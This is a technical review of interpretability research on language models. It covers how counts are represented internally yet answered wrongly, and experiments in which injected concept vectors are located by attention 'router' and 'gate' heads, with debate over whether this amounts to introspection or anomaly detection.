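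We now patch from the second case into the first, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The cases differ by $(4, 0)$ in those neurons, and the projection of this difference onto the direction is $(2, 2)$. The patched neuron values are therefore $(5, 2, 3)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 3 = 7$.

The patch only seems to show which direction carries the number, because it combines a neuron that varies without affecting the output with a constant neuron that does affect it. Copying the first two neurons completely gives $(7, 0, 3)$, and the output stays at 3.

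The paper suggests removing the part of the direction that can't affect later layers and then patching again. In this example, that would leave only the second neuron, which is 0 in both cases, so the patch would have no effect. It also helps to check whether the part that affects the output varies across normal prompts.

The same problem can occur in a real model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a direction in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small, from the task with "Mary" and "John". Patching this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while patching the whole MLP output increased it by 8 percent. But a direction that the earlier researchers had validated also had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at its location, so a larger effect suggests an illusion but doesn't prove one. Other researchers have replied that such effects can still be meaningful.

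The results for Haiku are less vulnerable to this problem. The researchers chose the count subspace by using the average vectors, rather than by searching for a direction that would change the answer. Deleting the subspace also damaged normal line breaking, which wouldn't happen if the model had never used it.

### Correct counts inside models that answer wrongly

Several studies from 2026 report that a model can represent the right count and still answer incorrectly. *RepProbe* (2026) found this even in models that count repeated actions in videos. The models' answers clustered around a few numbers, while a probe recovered the true count much more accurately. The studies disagree about what prevents the count from reaching the answer.

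Garcia argues that the model encodes the count in directions that are poorly aligned with its output vectors for numbers. In Qwen3-8B, a probe at the final token in layer 2 recovered counts from 1 to 9 with 96 percent accuracy, but the model chose the correct digit 13.7 percent of the time, even when restricted to digits. The average cosine between the count directions and the output vectors for numbers was 0.016, about the same as for random directions. The average cosine was 0.115 for a probe that predicted the model's actual next token.

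Retraining only the nine output vectors for the digits raised accuracy to 60.7 percent when the model had to choose a digit, but lowered it from 7.2 percent to zero when the model could generate freely. Small changes to the query and value weights raised accuracy in free generation to 83.1 percent.

The low cosine is limited evidence, because an early count doesn't need to resemble an output vector. Later layers can transform it. In GPT-2 small, for example, the position signal helps to select a name without resembling the name. The success of retraining attention suggests that the problem often begins before the output step, and Garcia also concludes that the earlier layers contribute. But the retraining result is ambiguous too, since retraining could have taught the model a new way to count instead of repairing the old one.

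### Do late layers suppress the right count?

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* attributes errors in counting letters to the last layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last MLP layer widened the gap between the wrong and right answers by about 4 percentage points, the last attention layer by about 9, and the last MLP layer by about 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP layer accounted for almost all of the effect, widening the gap by about 7.5 points.

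However, these measurements include only wrong answers. The wrong answer must have the higher probability by the end of the network in every case, so some late layer is likely to appear to suppress the right one. Measuring correct answers as well would show whether the same layers damage the count more generally.

Some of the information also seems to be lost earlier, between the end of the word and the final token. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes were more than 80 percent accurate at the end of the word but consistently less accurate at the final token. No single attention head stood out as carrying the information between these positions, and restoring an individual head usually recovered less than 5 percent of the correct behaviour.

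For lists of repeated words, Venkatesh proposes more specifically that a late MLP layer overwrites the correct count with a fixed wrong answer. Given ten copies of "apple", Llama-3.2-1B output 8 and Llama-3.2-3B output 14.

The evidence for the smaller model doesn't fit this description well. For every tested length from 8 to 15, unembedding the vector before the suspected MLP layer gave 12 as the top number, and the layer then changed it to 8. In most cases, this replaced one wrong number with another. Because the 12 didn't vary with the length of the list, it doesn't indicate that the correct count was about to become the answer. Removing the layer's output never corrected an error, and for lists of eight words it changed the model's correct answer to 7.

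The explanation works better for the 3-billion-parameter model. Replacing the output of a late MLP layer with its average from lists of different words moved the answer towards the right count at every tested length. This corrected the answer for lists of 9 and 11 words, and changed it from 14 to 11 for lists of 10. Separating the words with commas fixed the error for 10 words. The late layer contributes to the mistake, but whether it does must depend on an earlier difference in how the model processes the list.

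### Several different faults

Ait Hou and colleagues had seven models count the items in the same 1,300 lists. Qwen 2.5-32B was always right for lists of ten common words but only 5 percent of the time for lists of eleven, where it tended to answer 12. Gemma 2-27B also often replaced odd numbers with nearby even ones. Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were nearly always too low, while OLMo 2-32B's clustered on a few numbers in the middle of the range.

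Every model counted random strings more accurately than common words, even though the strings had about four times as many tokens per item, so splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain these errors. The strings may have been easier to tell apart.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors by multiplying a late MLP layer's output by −0.5. This fixed 20 percent of the odd-length errors in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25 percent in the 14-billion-parameter version, but only 5.5 percent in Gemma 2-27B, which had made similar mistakes. In one test across Qwen's answers, the change fixed 84 errors but created 182 new ones.

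The preference for certain numbers seems to come partly from training. In the base version of Qwen 2.5-32B, accuracy on lists of common words was 47 percentage points higher for even lengths than for odd ones. After instruction tuning, the gap was 77 points. These results suggest that learned answer preferences can compete with the count, though they don't identify the training examples responsible.

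The available evidence best fits the explanation that several faults cause the errors. Late MLP layers contribute to some errors, but retraining attention also helps, which suggests that others start earlier. Better probes alone can't show which explanation is right, because the same count could be decoded under any of them.

Asking a model to list the items before giving the total raised accuracy to between 97 and 100 percent in Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B. Work by Shan and colleagues helps explain why. When Qwen3-8B reasons step by step, some heads attend mainly to the next record instead of spreading their attention over all the records. In prompts with ten records, a classifier identified the running count with 98 percent accuracy from the reasoning steps, compared with 46 percent from the original records when the model answered directly.

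## Reporting which token was altered inside the model

In counting experiments, a larger count often comes with a longer prompt, but another kind of experiment keeps the text the same. Researchers give the model a list, add a vector to the residual stream at one position in the list, and ask the model which position they altered. Because the text doesn't change, the model can do better than chance only by using the altered vector. That vector is at an earlier token, so attention has to carry information about it to the final token.

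The added vector usually stands for a concept. To make one for "volcanoes", researchers save the vector at the end of "Tell me about volcanoes", subtract the average vector for many other words, and scale the result to a length of 1. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) introduced this kind of test by asking Claude models whether they noticed an "injected thought".

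### A yes-or-no question can mislead

In *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) tried a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the revised version, they asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and measured how much the added vector raised the logit for "yes" relative to "no". They then added the same vectors while asking questions whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

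The vector raised "yes" almost equally for both kinds of question. The two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were also similar in size. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) reports an average difference between them of −0.006 logits over 40 combinations of layer and strength, which is indistinguishable from zero. The apparent detection was therefore a general shift towards "yes". The paper notes that Lindsey found no such shift in the much larger Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, so the problem may be limited to smaller models.

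### Choosing one of ten sentences

A general preference for "yes" can't help a model choose between numbered sentences. Hahami and colleagues therefore listed ten sentences, added the vector to every token of one of them, and started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply the number. It was right up to 88 percent of the time when they added the vector at layer 2, compared with 10 percent for guessing. When they added it at layers 11 to 20, accuracy fell to chance or below.

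The researchers also measured attention from the final token in lists of five sentences. In layer 3, right after the change, attention increased most at the altered sentence in all 32 heads. This is weak evidence about which heads matter, because a large added vector changes the keys at that sentence, so many heads may attend there without affecting the answer. When the researchers unembedded the final token's vector, the right number ranked first in 28 percent of cases at layer 4, 60 percent at layer 12 and 72 percent at layer 20.

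Hahami and colleagues suggest that late changes fail because too few layers remain to turn the signal into an answer, and because the signal fades as it passes through the network. Experiments on individual heads suggest another possible reason.

### A version with single tokens

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, altered a single token instead of a sentence and let the model answer that nothing had changed. Their prompt lists ten words, as in "TOKEN 0: technique TOKEN 1: elements TOKEN 2: treatments", and asks for the label of the altered one or "none". At the chosen token $p$, they change the residual stream to

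$$h_p' = h_p + \alpha\,|h_p|\,v$$

where $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. They searched for the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy. These were layer 3 and strength 3 for Qwen3-4B, layer 0 and strength 6 for Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 0 and strength 5 for Gemma-3-12B, with layers numbered from zero.

These are large changes. If the concept vector is perpendicular to the original vector, adding it at a strength of 6 reduces the cosine between the original and altered vectors to $1/\sqrt{37} \approx 0.16$.

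The labels were digits, letters or number words, either in their usual order or shuffled. With shuffled labels, the fifth word might have the label 2, so a model that had only learned to say "4" for the fifth place would be wrong. The table shows averages over the three kinds of label:

| Model | Right place, usual order | Right place, shuffled | "None" when nothing changed, usual order | "None" when nothing changed, shuffled |
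|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 59% | 50% | 93% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 31% | 87% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79% | 53% | 97% | 79% |

All the localisation scores are well above the 10 percent expected from guessing among the places, even though an answer of "none" counts as a mistake. When Qwen and Gemma named a place in an altered run, it was correct about 87 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Llama.

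Llama could sometimes locate an altered token even though it could not reliably detect whether a prompt had been altered. With shuffled digits, it reported a location on 87 percent of the unaltered prompts, but it still identified the altered token 36 percent of the time.

These accuracies are for unusually favourable concepts. Zou and colleagues screened the models' English vocabulary, kept the 300 words whose vectors the model located best, and used 100 of these for the final test. The test set had new list words, so memorised prompts don't explain the result. But accuracy was much lower for concepts that had passed an earlier screening round and ranked near the bottom of the last one, at 2 percent in Qwen, 21 percent in Llama and 18 percent in Gemma.

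### Is any large change enough?

Zou and colleagues ran two controls to test simpler explanations. When they put the concept word in the list without adding a vector, the models named its position at most 11 percent of the time, so the word's meaning alone doesn't explain the results. They also replaced the concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. Accuracy fell to 0.8 percent in Qwen, 6.7 percent in Llama and zero in Gemma. These scores are below chance because the models mostly answered "none", about as often as when nothing had changed.

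The researchers conclude that the models respond to what was added, not just to the size of the change. But the comparison is uneven because the researchers screened only the concepts for success, not the random vectors. Unscreened concepts might also do badly. A fairer test would screen many random vectors in the same way.

Other experiments show that models can also locate changes that carry no meaning. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of one of two sentences, either by adding random noise or by setting random entries of the attention and MLP outputs to zero. All eight models identified the disturbed sentence at least about 80 percent of the time, and most reached 100 percent. At moderate strengths, the models still answered more than 95 percent of simple questions correctly,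 such as which sentence was about animals, so they weren't just drawn to the disturbed sentence.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, added vectors to one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B. When they did this at layer 6, the model identified the altered sentence 43 percent of the time for concept vectors and 33 percent for random ones, compared with 11 percent by chance. Unlike the test with single tokens, these experiments changed whole sentences and didn't offer "none" as an answer. A model may be able to locate a random vector when it has to pick a sentence, but still answer "none" when it has that option.

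### When the location reaches the final token

To find the layer at which the altered place can be identified from the final token's vector, Zou and colleagues sorted these vectors into ten clusters at each layer. They matched each cluster to a place using training examples and tested the match on new ones. In every model, accuracy rose sharply at one layer, which was layer 24 of 36 in Qwen, layer 17 of 32 in Llama and layer 29 of 48 in Gemma. One layer earlier, the vectors for different places largely overlapped.

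Accuracy was already above chance in the layer before the jump, so some information about the location had arrived by then. Clustering finds only the largest differences between vectors, while a trained probe can pick out much smaller ones. The jump therefore marks the layer where the location becomes one of the main differences between the vectors.

A probe can also find the location much earlier in training than the model can report it. In OLMo 3 32B, with the change at layer 0, a probe on the final token at layer 24 identified the altered sentence 98 percent of the time after only 8.4 billion tokens of training. The model's own reports were correct 11 percent of the time, which is chance. By the end of training, the probe reached 99 percent and the model 90 percent. The probe reached 37 percent before any training, so an attention layer with random weights evidently carries some of this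 information.

Rubin and colleagues also confirmed the route directly. When they blocked all later tokens from attending to the altered sentence in the layers after the change, every trace of the change disappeared from those tokens.

### Router heads read the next token

Zou and colleagues used the sharp rise in clustering accuracy to choose a layer in which to look for important heads. They patched heads one at a time at the final token, using outputs from an unaltered run. Patching most heads barely changed accuracy. The largest drops came from one or two heads per model, in the same layer where the location became visible: heads 29 and 31 in Qwen, head 24 in Llama, and heads 1 and 11 in Gemma. The researchers call these router heads. Their outputs also formed separate clusters for the ten places, while those of the other heads in the same layer did not.

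A router head attends mainly to the token right after the altered word, not to the word itself. For example, when the researchers altered "speed" in "TOKEN 5: speed TOKEN 6: variables", the head's attention rose at the second "TOKEN". The added vector changes only the residual stream at "speed", so some earlier head must have copied information from there to the next token. The final token therefore receives the location in at least two steps.

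This may help explain why the model fails to detect changes made to sentences in later layers. If the heads that copy information to the next token come before layer 11, they can't copy a change made in that layer, even though Llama's router head is later, in layer 17. This explanation is a guess, because Zou and colleagues didn't identify the copying heads and Hahami and colleagues used a different prompt.

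To test whether the place a router head reads determines the answer, Zou and colleagues altered one word but forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different word. This is how the models answered, averaged over the six label settings:

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word before the token the heads now read | 63.2% | 70.0% | 36.0% |
| The word the researchers altered | 1.6% | 3.9% | 27.6% |
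| Another word | 2.3% | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| None | 32.9% | 17.9% | 30.8% |

In Qwen and Llama, the answer mostly followed the heads' attention. The effect was weaker in Gemma, where the altered word remained the more common answer with ordered digits and ordered number words. Gemma probably has other heads that also carry the location.

The result also shows that router heads in Qwen and Llama must sometimes copy a place from a token that the added vector never affected. In half of the pairs of places, the head reads a token before the altered word, where the causal mask prevents the vector from having any effect. If the new place became the answer only in the other half, it could account for at most 50 percent of all answers, but in these models it accounts for more. The altered vector affects where the head reads, and the token it reads already holds something that identifies the word in the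 list.

A router head could be carrying the label itself or a pointer to the word's place. The success with shuffled labels doesn't settle which, because a token can hold whichever label its own prompt uses. One test would be to copy the head's output from one prompt into another whose labels are in a different order. The model would answer with the first prompt's label if the head carries the label itself, and with the second prompt's label for the same place if it carries a pointer.

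### Gate heads affect whether the model reports a place

The final token's vector starts to show whether the model will name a place or say "none" before it clearly shows which place. Zou and colleagues searched the layers in between for heads that affect this choice. They trained a selection of 32 heads to have the largest joint effect. This makes it easier to find heads that can substitute for one another than testing heads one at a time does. They did this twice, once to make an unaltered run name a place and once to make an altered run answer "none". The two groups share 16 to 18 heads.

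The 32 gate heads are only 3 to 4 percent of all the heads in a model, which may make the circuit look smaller than it is. They are 14 percent of the heads in the searched layers of Qwen, and 25 percent in those of Llama and Gemma.

Replacing gate heads' outputs changed how often the models named any place, right or wrong:

| Run and replacement | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
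| Unaltered run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Unaltered run, gate outputs from an altered run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Altered run | 62.3% | 74.7% | 76.2% |
| Altered run, gate outputs from an unaltered run | 18.5% | 39.3% | 19.3% |

The researchers selected the heads using only ordered digits, but the effect also held for new concepts and new words, and for all six label settings. This is more informative than the effect itself, which is expected from heads trained to change the answer. During the search, random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had smaller effects.

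Providing the location isn't enough to make the model report it. When Zou and colleagues inserted router outputs from an altered run into an unaltered one and kept the gate outputs unchanged, the share of answers naming a place changed little, from 10.6 to 14.1 percent in Qwen, from 37.2 to 42.7 percent in Llama, and from 12.2 to 9.8 percent in Gemma.

Router heads have some effect on whether the model reports a change. With gate outputs from an altered run, Gemma named a place 62.6 percent of the time when its router heads could respond, and 42.7 percent when the researchers held them at their unaltered values.

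### Crossing the two sources

To check which group determines the place, the researchers patched an unaltered run with gate outputs from a run that altered one word and router outputs from a run that altered another. If both groups carried the location equally strongly, the answers should divide between the two words. They didn't:

| Answer | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
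| Word altered in the router heads' run | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| Word altered in the gate heads' run | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| One of the other eight words | 9% | 33% | 16% |
| None | 50% | 26% | 39% |

The model answered with the router heads' word about 8 to 13 times as often as with the gate heads' word, but it still did so in only about two fifths of the trials.

The "none" answers show that the gate outputs often fail to make the model report any place. This fits the previous experiment, where inserting them into an unaltered run had a large effect but never made the model report a place as often as it does in an altered run. The 32 heads probably don't include everything that normally triggers a report.

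Answering with one of the other eight words is a different kind of failure, because the model reports a change but names a place from neither run. This happened mostly in Llama, which also names a place on many prompts where nothing has changed. Llama almost never answered "none" in the crossed experiment with shuffled digits. Some of these answers are therefore probably its usual false alarms. When the models named a place, they gave the router heads' word about 76 percent of the time in Qwen, 66 percent in Gemma and only 51 percent in Llama.

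### How the change reaches the gate heads

Why do gate heads respond to some concepts more than others? For each gate head, Zou and colleagues split the change in the attention score at token $t$ into two parts:

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t \cdot q' + k_t \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Here $q'$ is the final token's query in the altered run, $k_t$ is the original key, and $\Delta$ marks a change from the unaltered run. The first part comes from changed keys at earlier tokens and the second from a changed query at the final token. In every model, removing the first part reduced accuracy more than removing the second.

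A large change in a key has no effect if it is perpendicular to the query. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys along the main direction by only 8 to 22 percent more than concepts they located poorly, but the query's overlap with that direction was 20 to 80 percent larger. A change's alignment with the query therefore seems to matter more than its size. This evidence comes from comparing two groups of concepts, and the researchers haven't yet changed the alignment directly to test whether accuracy changes with it.

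The added vector can affect a gate head's output by changing where the head reads or by changing the values it copies. The researchers removed each effect from all 32 heads together. For the well-located concepts, with ordered digits, accuracy was:

| Removed from the gate heads | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Effect of changed attention weights | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
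| Effect of changed values | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |

In Qwen and Gemma, gate heads evidently matter mostly because they copy a trace of the change to the final token. Llama depends on gate heads much less. Router heads seem to work in nearly the opposite way, since the change affects where they attend, and they can copy its position from an unaltered token.

### An account based on MLP layers

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) report what looks like a different result for Gemma 3 27B. They added a concept vector at layer 37 and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought, but not where it was. They studied the MLP layers with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that approximate an MLP layer using many features, most of them inactive at any one time.

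Macar and colleagues found features, which they call gate features, that favour the answer "No" and are most active when no vector has been added. An added vector activates a very large number of other features in earlier layers, called "evidence carriers", which suppress the gate features. When the researchers reset the top gate features to their normal, active level in runs with an added vector, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. The gate features therefore hold back a report, unlike the gate heads found by Zou and colleagues, which pass on the information that prompts one.

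Macar and colleagues saw little effect from removing any one attention layer, while removing the MLP output of layer 45 reduced detection from 39.0 to 24.2 percent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence for gate heads. Other attention layers may have compensated for the missing one, whereas Zou and colleagues replaced 32 heads at once. The vector may also have been present at the final token itself, so that attention didn't need to carry it there. Features at that token responded most in the next layer, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

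Attention plays a larger role in *Latent Introspection* (2026), which altered only an earlier part of the text, so the 32-billion-parameter model could detect the change only by reading stored keys and values. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, but intermediate layers held a clearer signal, and a better prompt made much of it appear in the output. Gate heads could deliver such a signal to the final token, where MLP layers determine whether the model answers "no". Patching the gate heads and MLP layers in the same model would test whether they form one circuit.

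### Introspection or anomaly detection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that such models may notice only that something is unusual, not that someone has changed their internal state. They compared added vectors with prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these prompts as internal changes too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell the prompts from the added vectors.

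Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be the first stage of introspection. In their view, a report fails to count as introspection only if the model translates the change directly into an answer. They argue that the gate experiments are evidence against direct translation, since models often don't report a location even when the router heads supply it. But a simple alarm combined with a separate location signal would produce the same behavior, so the experiments don't show that a model represents its own state as such.

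The attention route is the same on either view, because with the text fixed, information about the location still has to travel from the altered token to the final one. The objection does raise the question of whether the same heads also carry information about unusual text. To test this, one could give the models Singh and colleagues' prompts and replace the gate heads' outputs with those from an ordinary prompt. If the models then stopped falsely reporting internal changes, the heads would be responding to more than added vectors.

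### Other layers and the missing MLP step

Zou and colleagues studied the heads at only one injection layer and strength per model, but the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Rubin and colleagues found that reporting accuracy in OLMo 3 32B was 90 percent for a change at layer 0 but 38 percent for a change at layer 6 that was equally strong relative to the usual vector length at each layer. Repeating the head experiments with changes at several layers would show whether the same router and gate heads are involved each time.

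The six label settings also use the same basic prompt, and the largest of the three models has 12 billion parameters. The researchers did not examine how MLP layers process the signal. An MLP layer could turn the altered vector into a form that attention heads detect, or turn a router head's output into a label.
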